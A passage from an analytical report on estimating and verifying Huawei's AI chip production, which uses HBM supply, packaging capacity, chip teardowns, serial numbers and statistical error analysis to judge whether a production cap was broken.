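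Extra revenue would not prove a crime even if all of it came from HBM, because some HBM can legally enter China inside finished chips. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

Korean memory inside a 950DT would be a better sign of recent smuggling. That chip needs 24-gigabyte stacks of HBM3 or better, while Huawei's stockpile was mostly 16-gigabyte HBM2E, so Huawei could not simply have taken the memory from there.

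### How the 2025 forecast turned out

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. They concluded that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascend chips in 2026, and fewer than it made in 2025.

Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips from Chinese HBM looks almost the same, but it is for a different chip. A 910C needs eight stacks and a 950DT needs four, so 240,000 950DTs imply only about 1.4 million stacks from CXMT, 30 per cent fewer than the forecast. The real number may be lower still. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from late October, says CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its output was usable, compared with around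 70 per cent at SK Hynix.

The forecast of total output seems to have been much too low, mainly because Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, that avoids HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered ordinary memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei gave the 950PR the narrower task of processing users' prompts before another chip generates the answer, which takes less memory bandwidth. The 2026 estimate includes 750,000 of these chips. Without them, it falls to 750,000, slightly below Huawei's 2025 output of about 800,000. The forecast of a decline may therefore prove right for chips that use HBM.

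CXMT has enough factories to make far more HBM. At 17 good stacks per wafer, half of its roughly 300,000 wafers a month would give about 30 million stacks a year. But Wang and colleagues report that ordinary memory is more profitable and provides more than three times as many bits per wafer. CXMT's total capacity is therefore a poor indicator of HBM supply, and its HBM output could rise quickly if the government pushed it to accept lower profits.

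CXMT's accounts used to give a rough upper limit on its HBM supply. Ordinary memory provided about 99 per cent of its $8.6 billion revenue in 2025, which leaves about $86 million for everything else. At $15 per gigabyte, that would equal at most 240,000 HBM stacks of 24 gigabytes. In the first nine months of 2026 CXMT earned $40 billion, and 1 per cent of that would equal 1.1 million stacks. An increase in HBM large enough to supply most of the estimated 950DTs could now be too small to change the rounded revenue shares.

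### When memory stops being a good indicator

If the 950PR uses ordinary memory, counting HBM stacks already misses half of the estimated Ascends. But Huawei describes the memory in both versions of the 950 as its own HBM, without saying who makes it. Epoch AI disagrees because the 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and because a purported image of the chip shows memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. If Huawei is right, some supplier has provided HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips, and published estimates of Chinese output are far too low.

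Logic dies could also become the scarcest input. With the fewest wafers and lowest yield in the previous section, Huawei could finish only about 700,000 Ascend 950s a year after packaging losses, compared with 1.07 million in the memory-based estimate. Epoch AI says that logic or packaging might run out first, in which case its HBM-based forecasts would be upper limits.

Memory will probably reveal less about China's position by 2028. Epoch AI compares what Nvidia can produce with what Huawei can produce from Chinese HBM alone:

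| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

An analyst who tracked only HBM would think Huawei had closed most of the gap, but the gap in computing power would have shrunk by only half. Huawei's main disadvantage would have shifted from the amount of memory to the speed of the chips that use it. Huawei could then pair more logic with each gigabyte of memory, but this would require more of SMIC's wafers and might make them the scarcest input again.

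### Packaging capacity as a second check

Packagers measure advanced packaging capacity in interposer wafers, so an analyst can check a production estimate against that capacity by estimating how many wafers the chips would need. If a 950 takes an interposer of about 1,500 mm² and a 910C takes 2,500 mm² in total, a 300 mm wafer provides enough for about 30 units of the 950 or 15 of the 910C. These areas are illustrative, based on the size of the dies and memory stacks.

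With an 80 per cent packaging yield, the estimated 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs would need about 80,000 interposer wafers a year, or 6,700 a month. If the 950PR does not need a large interposer because its memory sits further away, the requirement falls to about 4,100 a month. If Chinese packagers had only 3,000 suitable wafers a month, Huawei would make fewer chips than the memory-based estimate in either case.

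In 2025 DIGITIMES forecast that packagers worldwide would be able to process 1.313 million such wafers in 2026, with TSMC reaching 88,000 a month by the end of the year. Huawei would need about 6 per cent of that total. But most of the capacity is outside China, and US rules restrict packaging for Huawei there, so the analyst needs a figure for Chinese plants that can do this work. Older forecasts also need checking against newer reports, because DIGITIMES thought a shortage unlikely in 2026, yet packaging was already tight by April.

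China is adding advanced packaging capacity. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) counted nearly ten large projects announced between May and July, worth almost 40 billion yuan in total. Some are for car chips, and plants announced in mid-2026 will add little to that year's output. Liao, in *Inside China’s Advanced Packaging Rush*, still sees gaps in interposer capacity, yield control and HBM mounting, so a new plant's advertised capacity may overstate how many AI chips it can assemble.

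Stacking the memory is a separate packaging step with its own limit. CXMT is building a plant for it in Shanghai that should be ready by the end of 2026, with capacity for about 30,000 "units" a month, according to Tom's Hardware. If a unit is one stack, a full year's output would supply only about 72,000 950DTs after packaging losses. If a unit is a wafer, the plant could handle all the HBM wafers CXMT is expected to start each month by then, and could supply more than a million chips a year.

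## Taking chips apart to find out who made them

A laboratory can often find out where a particular chip's parts came from by taking it apart, which the industry calls a teardown. Sales records, wafer counts and memory balances do not show this. Teardowns of Huawei products showed that SMIC could make 7 nm phone processors and that TSMC had made the dies in Huawei's AI chips.

### From a finished chip to a known process

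The laboratory first needs a sample. Anyone can buy a Huawei phone, but Ascend chips go into servers for Chinese companies, and few reach foreign laboratories. TechInsights (2025), a Canadian firm that has opened several generations of Huawei chips, announced in August 2025 that it had received an Ascend 910C and finished its first analyses.

Technicians then X-ray the package to see how its parts fit together, remove the outer material and separate the memory from the logic. Markings on the parts may give the maker, the model and sometimes a date. For example, Ahmad and Wagner opened Huawei phones for their study of the Kirin 9030 and found one CXMT memory package with a code for week 45 of 2025. Markings can be missing or false, so the laboratory also checks the silicon itself.

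Technicians grind the logic die down layer by layer and photograph the circuits. They also cut thin slices through the die for an electron microscope, in two directions because wires in successive layers run at right angles to each other. From the images, they measure the pitch, or repeat distance, of the transistor fins, gates and wires. They also measure the height of the standard cells, the small blocks of transistors from which designers build logic.

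Finally, the laboratory compares these measurements with those of a chip from a known process. Cutting the chip in the wrong place can give misleading results. Ahmad and Wagner, for example, thought they had found an unusual type of logic in the Kirin's graphics processor, until a chemical analysis showed that they had cut through the memory beside it.

A teardown can also improve the weakest figure in the estimate of scanner throughput, the number of passes per wafer. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete set of photomasks for SMIC's N+3 process. Only paying customers can see the details, so most outside analysts still rely on rougher figures.

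### SMIC's 7 nm phone chip

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023 without saying who had made its processor. TechInsights opened the phone and found that SMIC had made the chip on N+2, its second 7 nm-class process. SMIC's earlier 7 nm chips, for bitcoin mining, were easier to make because they lacked the dense memory circuits of a phone processor, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. The phone chip therefore showed that SMIC had both kept its process running and improved it.

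This was strong evidence about the effect of American controls. The October 2022 rules aimed to push Chinese chipmaking back to processes less advanced than 14 nm, but less than a year later SMIC was selling a more complex 7 nm chip than before. However, CSIS notes that SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, so much of the development came before the rules.

The chip was weaker evidence of a breach. CSIS was sure that SMIC had used American technology, because every 7 nm fab used it, but SMIC could have obtained much of it legally. From December 2020, US policy was to deny licences for tools "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nm and below. But nearly all the tools used to make those chips can also make older ones, as exporters pointed out in their applications. The Commerce Department approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers between November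 2020 and April 2021.

The phone also contained memory from SK Hynix, which said it had stopped doing business with Huawei after the US sanctions and was investigating. The teardown could show who made the memory but not who had sold it to Huawei.

A part's technology sometimes shows the earliest date it could have been made. The Kirin 9030 Pro that Ahmad and Wagner examined came with Samsung memory made with a process that entered volume production in 2022, so Huawei could not have bought this memory before the US licensing rule of August 2020. Either someone had a licence, or the memory reached Huawei in breach of the rule, perhaps through a middleman.

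### TSMC dies in Huawei's AI chips

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. This did not prove a breach, because the die might have come from the huge stock of chips Huawei built up before September 2020, since when TSMC says it has not supplied the company.

TSMC's order records linked the chip to the customer that had ordered it. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says it told the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a restricted company might have obtained a chip TSMC had made for a customer. It also suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025). A contract chipmaker has the layout of every chip it makes, so it can match a die to an order. A laboratory doesn't have these records, so it could not have identified Sophgo by studying the silicon.

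In an August letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) says that TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, which ordered them as its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei. The committee took the $500 million figure from SemiAnalysis, which also published Patel and colleagues' estimate of 2.9 million dies, so the two figures do not confirm each other. The teardown supports neither figure, because a few opened chips cannot show how many dies Huawei received.

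A year later, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer 910C, along with an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC replied that the dies appeared to be the same kind TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and that it had since stopped making them, according to a forum repost of Bloomberg's article, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件* ("Huawei's Ascend 910C reported to use advanced components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix").

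TSMC's explanation is plausible. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile of TSMC dies to last until about mid-2026, so finding one in a chip sold in 2025 does not show that TSMC was still supplying Huawei. TSMC dies in chips assembled well after mid-2026 would be more suspicious. They could mean that the stockpile was larger than 2.9 million dies, that Huawei had used it more slowly than expected, or that Huawei had found a new route to TSMC.

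Sources told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. That would be about twice the value of the Sophgo wafers, the same multiple as the Applied Materials penalty. Export-control fines of that size are rare. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to Huawei, or about 27 per cent of their value. At that rate, TSMC would pay about $136 million.

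TSMC had not paid a $1 billion fine by February 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) called that penalty the bureau's second-highest ever. In August the House committee still described the $1 billion fine as "potential". TSMC says it is cooperating with the authorities, but warns investors that it has limited ability to find out where its customers' chips end up.

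The affair led to the January 2025 rule that requires contract chipmakers to presume that advanced chips are restricted. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this rule had lost its force because it depended on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had stopped enforcing in May 2025. The chairman of the House committee, John Moolenaar, agreed that the rule's status was ambiguous but wrote that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other chipmakers were still following it.

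The dispute concerns dies that a chipmaker sends to an unvetted designer in a third country, where the next front company might appear. It does not affect direct sales to Huawei. The November 2026 rule closed part of this gap by requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. TSMC then reportedly held back some shipments while it checked its customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

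### Comparing SMIC's N+3 with TSMC's N6

When Huawei released the Kirin 9030 in late 2025, observers disagreed about whether its process was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it as N+3, which packs transistors much less tightly than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner also identified it as N+3, working at a new laboratory that SemiAnalysis set up to compete with TechInsights. They used a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process as their reference.

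The table gives their main results. The N+2 figures and N6's second wiring layer come from percentage differences that they report.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Pitch of the second wiring layer | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
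| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The last row is a weighted average of two common circuits, a simple logic gate (60 per cent) and a flip-flop, which stores one bit (40 per cent). The gate has four transistors and is usually three gate pitches wide. On N+3 it covers 3 × 57 × 228 = 38,988 nm², which gives 102.6 million transistors per mm². A flip-flop with 32 transistors and a width of 19 gate pitches would give 129.6 million. The average is then

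0.6 × 102.6 + 0.4 × 129.6 = 113.4 million transistors per mm²

The same assumptions give 107.7 for N6. Both processes have a gate pitch of 57 nm, so SMIC's entire 5 per cent lead comes from a cell that is 12 nm shorter. Ahmad and Wagner measured the pitch of one N6 wiring layer at about 43 nm but believe it is actually about 40 nm, which would be an error of 7 per cent. Cell height is probably easier to measure because the rows repeat many times, but the safest conclusion is still that the two densities are about equal.

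Density would therefore be a poor way to tell the two makers apart. The second wiring layer is much more useful. In that layer, SMIC fits three wires into the space of two gates, while N6 has one wire per gate. This ratio could also separate N+2 from TSMC's N7, although heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* says N+2 is reportedly a close copy of N7. Some other TSMC processes have used the three-to-two ratio, so a laboratory needs several measurements that point to the same maker.

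Laboratories may soon be unable to tell who made a chip by identifying its manufacturing process. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on the Chinese government's orders. If Hua Hong copies them closely, a laboratory will be able to recognise N+3 but may not know whether SMIC or Hua Hong made the chip. An analyst who attributed every N+3 chip to SMIC would then overestimate SMIC's output and miss Hua Hong's.

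The study also exposes a problem with using EUV as a yes-or-no test. Ahmad and Wagner found signs of quadruple patterning in N+3's lowest wiring layer, including wires of slightly different widths, which fits with SMIC having no EUV scanner. But they said their images could distinguish double from quadruple patterning but could not show which wavelength of light was used. If SMIC used a smuggled EUV scanner on a few layers, a teardown might raise suspicions without proving it.

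Matching N6's density doesn't mean SMIC can match N6's yield, because a teardown of chips that passed their tests can't show how many failed.

### How many chips to open

Taking apart a single Ascend 950PR could show whether it has one logic die or two, how large the dies are, and whether its memory is HBM. All three points are disputed, and the answers change estimates of Huawei's output by large factors. If the memory is HBM, the teardown might also show who made it.

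Estimating a share of production takes many more chips. Suppose a laboratory opens *n* chips, drawn at random, and finds TSMC dies in all of them. At 95 per cent confidence, the share of chips with dies from another maker could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five chips this is 45 per cent, for 30 about 10 per cent and for 100 about 3 per cent. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025, as quoted by TechPowerUp, that TSMC had made the dies for the "vast majority" of 910Bs and 910Cs. The few samples known to have reached laboratories could not establish that, so the claim presumably depends on SemiAnalysis's production estimates.

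The analyst multiplies the share by total output to get a quantity. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen Ascend chips contained smuggled HBM, the estimated share would be 30 per cent, give or take 9 points. With total output of 1.5 million chips, between about 315,000 and 585,000 would contain it, before allowing for any error in the total.

Random samples are hard to get. Chips from one server probably came from the same production batch, so opening eight of them may reveal little more than opening one. Chips that reach foreign laboratories through resellers may also differ from those that Huawei delivers to its largest customers. Even products of the same model can contain different parts. Ahmad and Wagner bought several phones of one model and found Samsung memory in some and CXMT memory in others.

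Analysts could afford larger samples by fully tearing down one chip of each version and sorting the rest with a quicker test. If SMIC's 910C die is slightly larger than TSMC's, as one estimate suggests, an X-ray or a photograph of the die might be enough to tell the two apart.

### Estimating output from serial numbers

Serial numbers could provide an estimate of total production without data on wafers or yield. Allied statisticians used this method on captured German tanks in the Second World War, mainly with gearbox numbers. They estimated that Germany had made 327 tanks in August 1942. German records later showed 342, while the estimate from ordinary intelligence had been about 1,550.

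If a maker numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an analyst sees *k* of them at random, the estimate of the total is

total = m + m ÷ k − 1

where *m* is the highest number seen. The analyst adds *m* ÷ *k* because the highest number in a sample usually falls short of the last number made by about the average gap between the numbers seen.

Suppose five chips have the numbers 2,900, 6,150, 11,400, 14,700 and 18,500. The estimate is 18,500 + 3,700 − 1, or about 22,200 chips. With only five chips, the true total could be as high as about 33,700 at 95 per cent confidence. With 50 chips and the same highest number, the estimate would be about 18,900 and the upper limit about 19,600.

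No one appears to have published an estimate of AI chip production based on this method. It works only if the maker numbers its chips in one unbroken sequence, which Huawei has no obligation to do. If Huawei used only every tenth number, the estimate would be ten times too high. If each packaging plant had its own sequence starting at 1, the estimate would be too low. If Huawei used random numbers, the method would not work at all, because the highest number would depend on how many digits Huawei used, not on how many chips it had made. Huawei could switch to random numbers at almost no cost, unless an agreement required each chip to carry a registered electronic identifier.

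Batch codes might allow a cruder estimate, because several chips share each code. If an analyst checked 30 randomly chosen chips, which form 435 possible pairs, and found three pairs with matching codes, they could estimate that there were about 435 ÷ 3 = 145 batches, assuming the batches were of similar size. With only three matches, the true number of batches could easily be half or twice that. The analyst would also need to know how many chips were in a batch to estimate the total number of chips.

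## Combining the estimates and deciding whether a limit was broken

Huawei's 2025 output is a good test of how well these methods work together, because several groups forecast it and a full-year figure now exists. The US government's forecast was the lowest. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). In September, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". The market research firm IDC later put Huawei's shipments at about 812,000 (The Decoder, *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*).

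The table also includes a forecast by Mizuho, quoted in Wccftech's *Mizuho*, and figures from Bloomberg and the brokerage Bernstein. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the Bloomberg and Bernstein figures alongside its own estimate.

| Source | Published | Ascend chips in 2025 | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mizuho | May 2025 | More than 700,000 | All versions of the 910 |
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | What Huawei could make; the origin of the dies is unclear |
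| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs, with dies from TSMC or SMIC |
| Bloomberg | September 2025 | About 300,000 | 910Cs only |
| Bernstein | 2025 | 700,000 | 350,000 910Cs and 350,000 910Bs |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | About 800,000 | 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs |
| IDC | 2026 | About 812,000 | AI accelerator cards shipped in China |

Patel and colleagues came within 1 per cent of IDC's figure, but IDC may have been counting something broader. IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that Nvidia made only 460,000 H20s that year, the best chip it could legally sell there. Most of the other cards were presumably cheaper models. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies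 will ship 2.123 million "high-end" accelerators in 2026, up 136 per cent. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards of all kinds. If IDC's total of 812,000 for Huawei also includes cheaper cards, Huawei shipped fewer 910 chips than that.

Cambricon's accounts provide a partial check on IDC's figure of 116,000 cards for the company. Cambricon reported selling 117,436 units, of which Epoch AI estimates that about 7,200 were small chips for devices outside data centres. IDC's figure is so close to Cambricon's total that it may include these small chips. The year before, they made up 36 per cent of Cambricon's units but only about 0.5 per cent of its revenue, so an analyst who counted every unit as a data-centre chip would have overstated the number of data-centre chips by more than half. Cambricon made 9 per cent more units than it sold in 2025, so its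 sales would understate its output under a cap on production.

### Why the figures differ

The official figure may not have covered chips with dies made abroad. A week before Kessler spoke, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the same number for all of China's advanced chips, including those for smartphones, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). The number can't cover all of those chips, because Huawei alone sells tens of millions of phones and other products with its own processors.

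The official limit of 200,000 more plausibly meant chips with SMIC logic dies and imported memory than chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, which Epoch AI suggests it may have meant. JP Morgan's estimate of 600,000 to 650,000 SMIC dies implies about 250,000 Ascend 910Cs after packaging losses, not far above the limit. China could have made far fewer with only its own memory. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, another Institute for Progress report, Adamson, Khan and colleagues cite an estimate that CXMT made 40,000 HBM stacks in 2025, enough for 5,000 910Cs.

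On that reading, Kessler and IDC could both be roughly right, since one would be counting Chinese-made dies and the other all finished chips. Alternatively, SMIC may have contributed much less. Adamson and colleagues noted in 2025 that forecasts of Chinese production were generally based on models of factory capacity, while every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained TSMC dies. The reported stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies was large enough to supply all of Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025. Even an estimate of total shipments that is accurate to 1 per cent can therefore be almost useless for working out how many dies SMIC made.

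Some of the disagreement comes from misreading. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations described 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. The Council also said that SemiAnalysis, which published their forecast, had estimated 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. Patel and colleagues had expected SMIC to make enough dies for almost 1.5 million chips, and their figure of about 300,000 finished chips was for 2026. The Council probably confused dies with chips and one year with the next.

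Comparing the estimates by computing power instead of number of chips changes the gaps between them. Adamson and colleagues converted five estimates for 2025 into equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a recent chip several times as fast as the H100. They counted a 910C as about 0.2 of a B300 and a 910B as about 0.1. The results ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300 equivalents. SemiAnalysis's was the highest, and Bloomberg's was 95,000. Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs account for about 60,000 of that, and the remaining 35,000 would correspond to about 350,000 910Bs. If so, SemiAnalysis's estimate is 24 per cent higher than Bloomberg's in chips but 54 per cent higher in computing power, because it includes more 910Cs.

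For 2026, SemiAnalysis expected a fall to 62,000 B300-equivalents, while Bloomberg's figures implied a rise to 160,000. The higher number is exactly 1.6 million dies at 0.1 B300-equivalents each, so it seems to be based on every die in Huawei's target ending up in a working chip. SemiAnalysis's forecast allowed for the memory shortage.

### How errors combine

An estimate based on wafers multiplies several uncertain numbers. The published figures suggest how uncertain they are:

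- Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity run from about 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, or 30,000 give or take a factor of 1.5.
- The share that goes to AI chips runs from about 16 to 35 per cent, also a factor of about 1.5 either way.
- Reported yields run from 20 to 40 per cent, a factor of about 1.4 either way.

Suppose each factor represents one standard error, so that the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying within it. If the three errors are independent, the analyst takes the logarithm of each factor, squares the logarithms, adds them and takes the square root:

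√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.4)²) = √(0.164 + 0.164 + 0.113) = 0.665

The combined factor is e^0.665, or about 1.9. This is less than the product of the three factors, 3.15, because independent errors partly cancel.

Under a cap of one million chips, an analyst who wanted to be two standard errors above the limit would need an estimate of

1 million × e^(2 × 0.665) = 3.8 million chips

before ruling out compliance. To rule out a breach with the same confidence, the estimate would have to be below about 260,000. Anything in between would be inconclusive, including every estimate of Huawei's 2025 output except the Commerce Department's.

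Better information about yield would help only a little. Even if the analyst knew the yield exactly, the combined factor would fall from 1.9 to 1.8, and the estimate needed to show a breach would still be 3.1 million. Capacity and allocation contribute more of the error than yield does.

If the errors are not independent, the combined error could be larger or smaller. If one over-optimistic source at SMIC supplied all three numbers, the errors could all be in the same direction, and one standard error would be a factor of 3.15. But the two shares above both come from dividing Morgan Stanley's estimate of 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips by different total capacities. An analyst who trusts the 7,000 can use it directly and ignore total capacity. If that estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.5, the combined factor falls to 1.7.

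### Why agreement can mislead

Averaging several estimates reduces the error only if their errors are independent. For two estimates with the same standard error *s*, measured in logarithms, and a correlation *r* between their errors, the standard error of the average is

s × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

If two estimates are each accurate to within a factor of 1.94 and their errors are unrelated, their average is accurate to within a factor of 1.60. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the factor is still 1.91, so the second estimate barely improves the accuracy.

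Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 has this problem. Epoch favoured SemiAnalysis's high estimate of 910C output because SemiAnalysis had done the most detailed work and knew the industry well. That is a sensible reason, but it means Epoch's total agrees with SemiAnalysis's because it relies on SemiAnalysis's work. IDC's figure may be more independent, although market researchers often use companies' own numbers and other analysts' estimates.

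Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 450,000 to 620,000. At Epoch's conversion rates, Bernstein's even split between 910Bs and 910Cs would come to about 390,000, well below that range. The range mostly reflects uncertainty about SemiAnalysis's numbers and the chips' speed, and makes little allowance for SemiAnalysis being wrong about the mix of the two chips.

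### Adding a second limit

An independent limit on production can narrow the range much more than another estimate of the same wafers. Suppose an analyst estimates from wafers that Huawei made 2 million chips, with a range of two standard errors running from about 530,000 to 7.6 million. That range is too wide to show whether Huawei broke a cap of one million. Suppose also that an independent study finds enough memory for 500,000 chips, with a standard error of a factor of 1.3. Even at two standard errors above that estimate, the memory would support only 845,000 chips. If every chip needed that kind of memory, Huawei could not have broken the cap, however many wafers SMIC processed.

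Something like this happened in 2025. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends if it had had enough HBM for all its dies. Their forecast allowed for the HBM shortage. If they had ignored it, their forecast would have been 45 per cent above IDC's figure instead of 1 per cent below it.

A limit of this kind can clear a producer, but it can't convict one. If the study had found memory for 5 million chips, Huawei might still have made only 500,000. To show a breach, the analyst needs a second estimate of actual output, for example from customers' purchases. Suppose that estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.4. Giving more weight to the more precise estimate, the combined standard error is

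1 ÷ √(1 ÷ 0.665² + 1 ÷ 0.336²) = 0.30

or a factor of 1.35. The combined estimate would then need to reach 1.8 million rather than 3.8 million to rule out compliance with the cap.

The analyst should check why two estimates differ before combining them. If the estimate from wafers is 3 million chips and the estimate from purchases is 600,000, the weighted average is about 830,000, but the gap more likely means that one of the methods has a basic mistake or that many of the dies are in storage.

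### Where to set the alarm

Requiring an estimate to exceed the cap by two standard errors protects honest producers from false accusations but misses many breaches. The next table shows both risks under a cap of one million chips, assuming that a compliant producer makes exactly one million and a cheating producer makes two million.

| Accuse if the estimate exceeds | False alarm, wafers alone | Missed breach, wafers alone | False alarm, two estimates | Missed breach, two estimates |
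| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 50% | 15% | 50% | 1% |
| 1.5 million | 27% | 33% | 9% | 17% |
| 2 million | 15% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 3.8 million | 2% | 83% | Under 0.1% | 98% |

No threshold works well when the estimate comes from wafers alone. Under the strictest standard of proof, a producer that made twice its allowance would escape accusation five times out of six. With two independent estimates, a threshold of 1.5 million chips keeps the risk of a false accusation and the risk of a missed violation both below one in five. A producer that stayed well under the cap would set off fewer false alarms than the table shows, and one that made 4 million chips would be much easier to catch.

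How much to trust an alarm also depends on how common cheating is. If one producer in ten cheats and the threshold is 2 million, only 27 per cent of alarms based on wafers alone would be genuine, because there are nine honest producers for every cheat. Using two estimates would raise that share to 84 per cent.

Governments then have to weigh the two kinds of mistake. If a false accusation does three times as much harm as a missed breach, accusing is worthwhile only when the probability of a breach exceeds

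3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75 per cent

A false accusation might destroy a working agreement, while a missed breach might let a rival gain a large advantage. Governments will disagree about which is worse. They can also set different thresholds for different responses. An estimate of 1.5 million might justify buying and opening more chips, while penalties would require much stronger evidence.

### How precise a count could be

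Some people expect intelligence agencies, which can use sources that public analysts lack, to count a rival's AI chips to within 5 per cent. They argue that companies will probably not try to hide their chips until quite late, so ordinary business records will exist for the earlier years. Governments negotiating an agreement could also help each other check those records.

Sceptics reply that public estimates of the same year's output, such as SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's, still differ by half. They doubt that agencies will soon do much better than independent researchers. A government might also refuse to trust records written by the other side's chipmakers, especially if it had little time to check them.

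Estimates of Nvidia's sales show how hard it would be for an outsider to estimate chip numbers to within 5 per cent. Nvidia publishes its data-centre revenue every quarter, and Epoch AI used this and reported prices to estimate that the company had sold 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disclosed a figure equal to 3 million, so the estimate was about 15 per cent too low. Epoch's estimate for the older Hopper generation was about 8 per cent too high, even though it had taken Huang's disclosure into account when setting its Hopper prices. Epoch thinks it may have assumed the wrong prices or divided revenue incorrectly between the generations. Huawei publishes much less, so an outsider should expect larger errors. An agency that obtained Huawei's order book could do better, but its accuracy would depend on whether the order book was complete.

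An estimate of all the chips a country owns may be more accurate than an estimate of one year's production, because errors in different years can cancel. If production were the same each year for ten years, and each year's estimate had an independent error of 20 per cent, the total would be accurate to about 6 per cent. But if the analyst made the same mistake about yield every year, the total would be off by the full 20 per cent. Errors also cancel less when production grows rapidly, because the latest year then makes up most of the total.

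The precision needed depends on how many chips an agreement would allow a country to keep. Suppose a country has one million chips and its rival fails to count 50,000 of them:

| Chips it may keep | Chips it really keeps | Excess over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | 550,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 150,000 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 70,000 | 250% |

An error equal to 5 per cent of a country's existing chips would be tolerable in an agreement that only slowed growth. If the agreement removed 90 per cent of those chips, the same error would leave the country with 15 per cent of them instead of 10, which is 50 per cent more than its rival intended. The optimists may therefore be right only about modest agreements.

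### What happens once the numbers matter

An indicator usually works best before anyone uses it for enforcement, because once a figure can lead to penalties, companies have a reason to change it without changing what it was supposed to measure. SMIC no longer reports revenue by node, though its reasons may have been partly commercial. Two distributors' sales of Samsung memory returned to normal after SemiAnalysis drew attention to them.

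When a rule defines a product narrowly, companies have a reason to redesign the product. The licence requirement for HBM covers only memory shipped by itself, and Patel and colleagues report that the distributors sent HBM to China in chips that did not work, apparently so that buyers could recover the memory. A count of loose HBM stacks would have missed these shipments, and a count of finished chips would have included chips that could not compute anything.

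Huawei probably left HBM out of the 950PR because the memory was scarce, but a cap based on HBM would also give it a reason to do so. Epoch AI notes that Huawei could use ordinary memory in future chips too, with lower bandwidth, although its roadmap shows no plan to do so.

A production count also depends on whether "chip" means a die or a package. Huang gave his Blackwell figure as 6 million "GPUs" because he counted the two dies in each package separately. For the next generation, Rubin, Nvidia switched from counting dies to counting packages. It announced one system as the NVL144 in 2025 and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026. Nvidia had no production cap to evade, but a company that did could halve its reported output by making the same switch.

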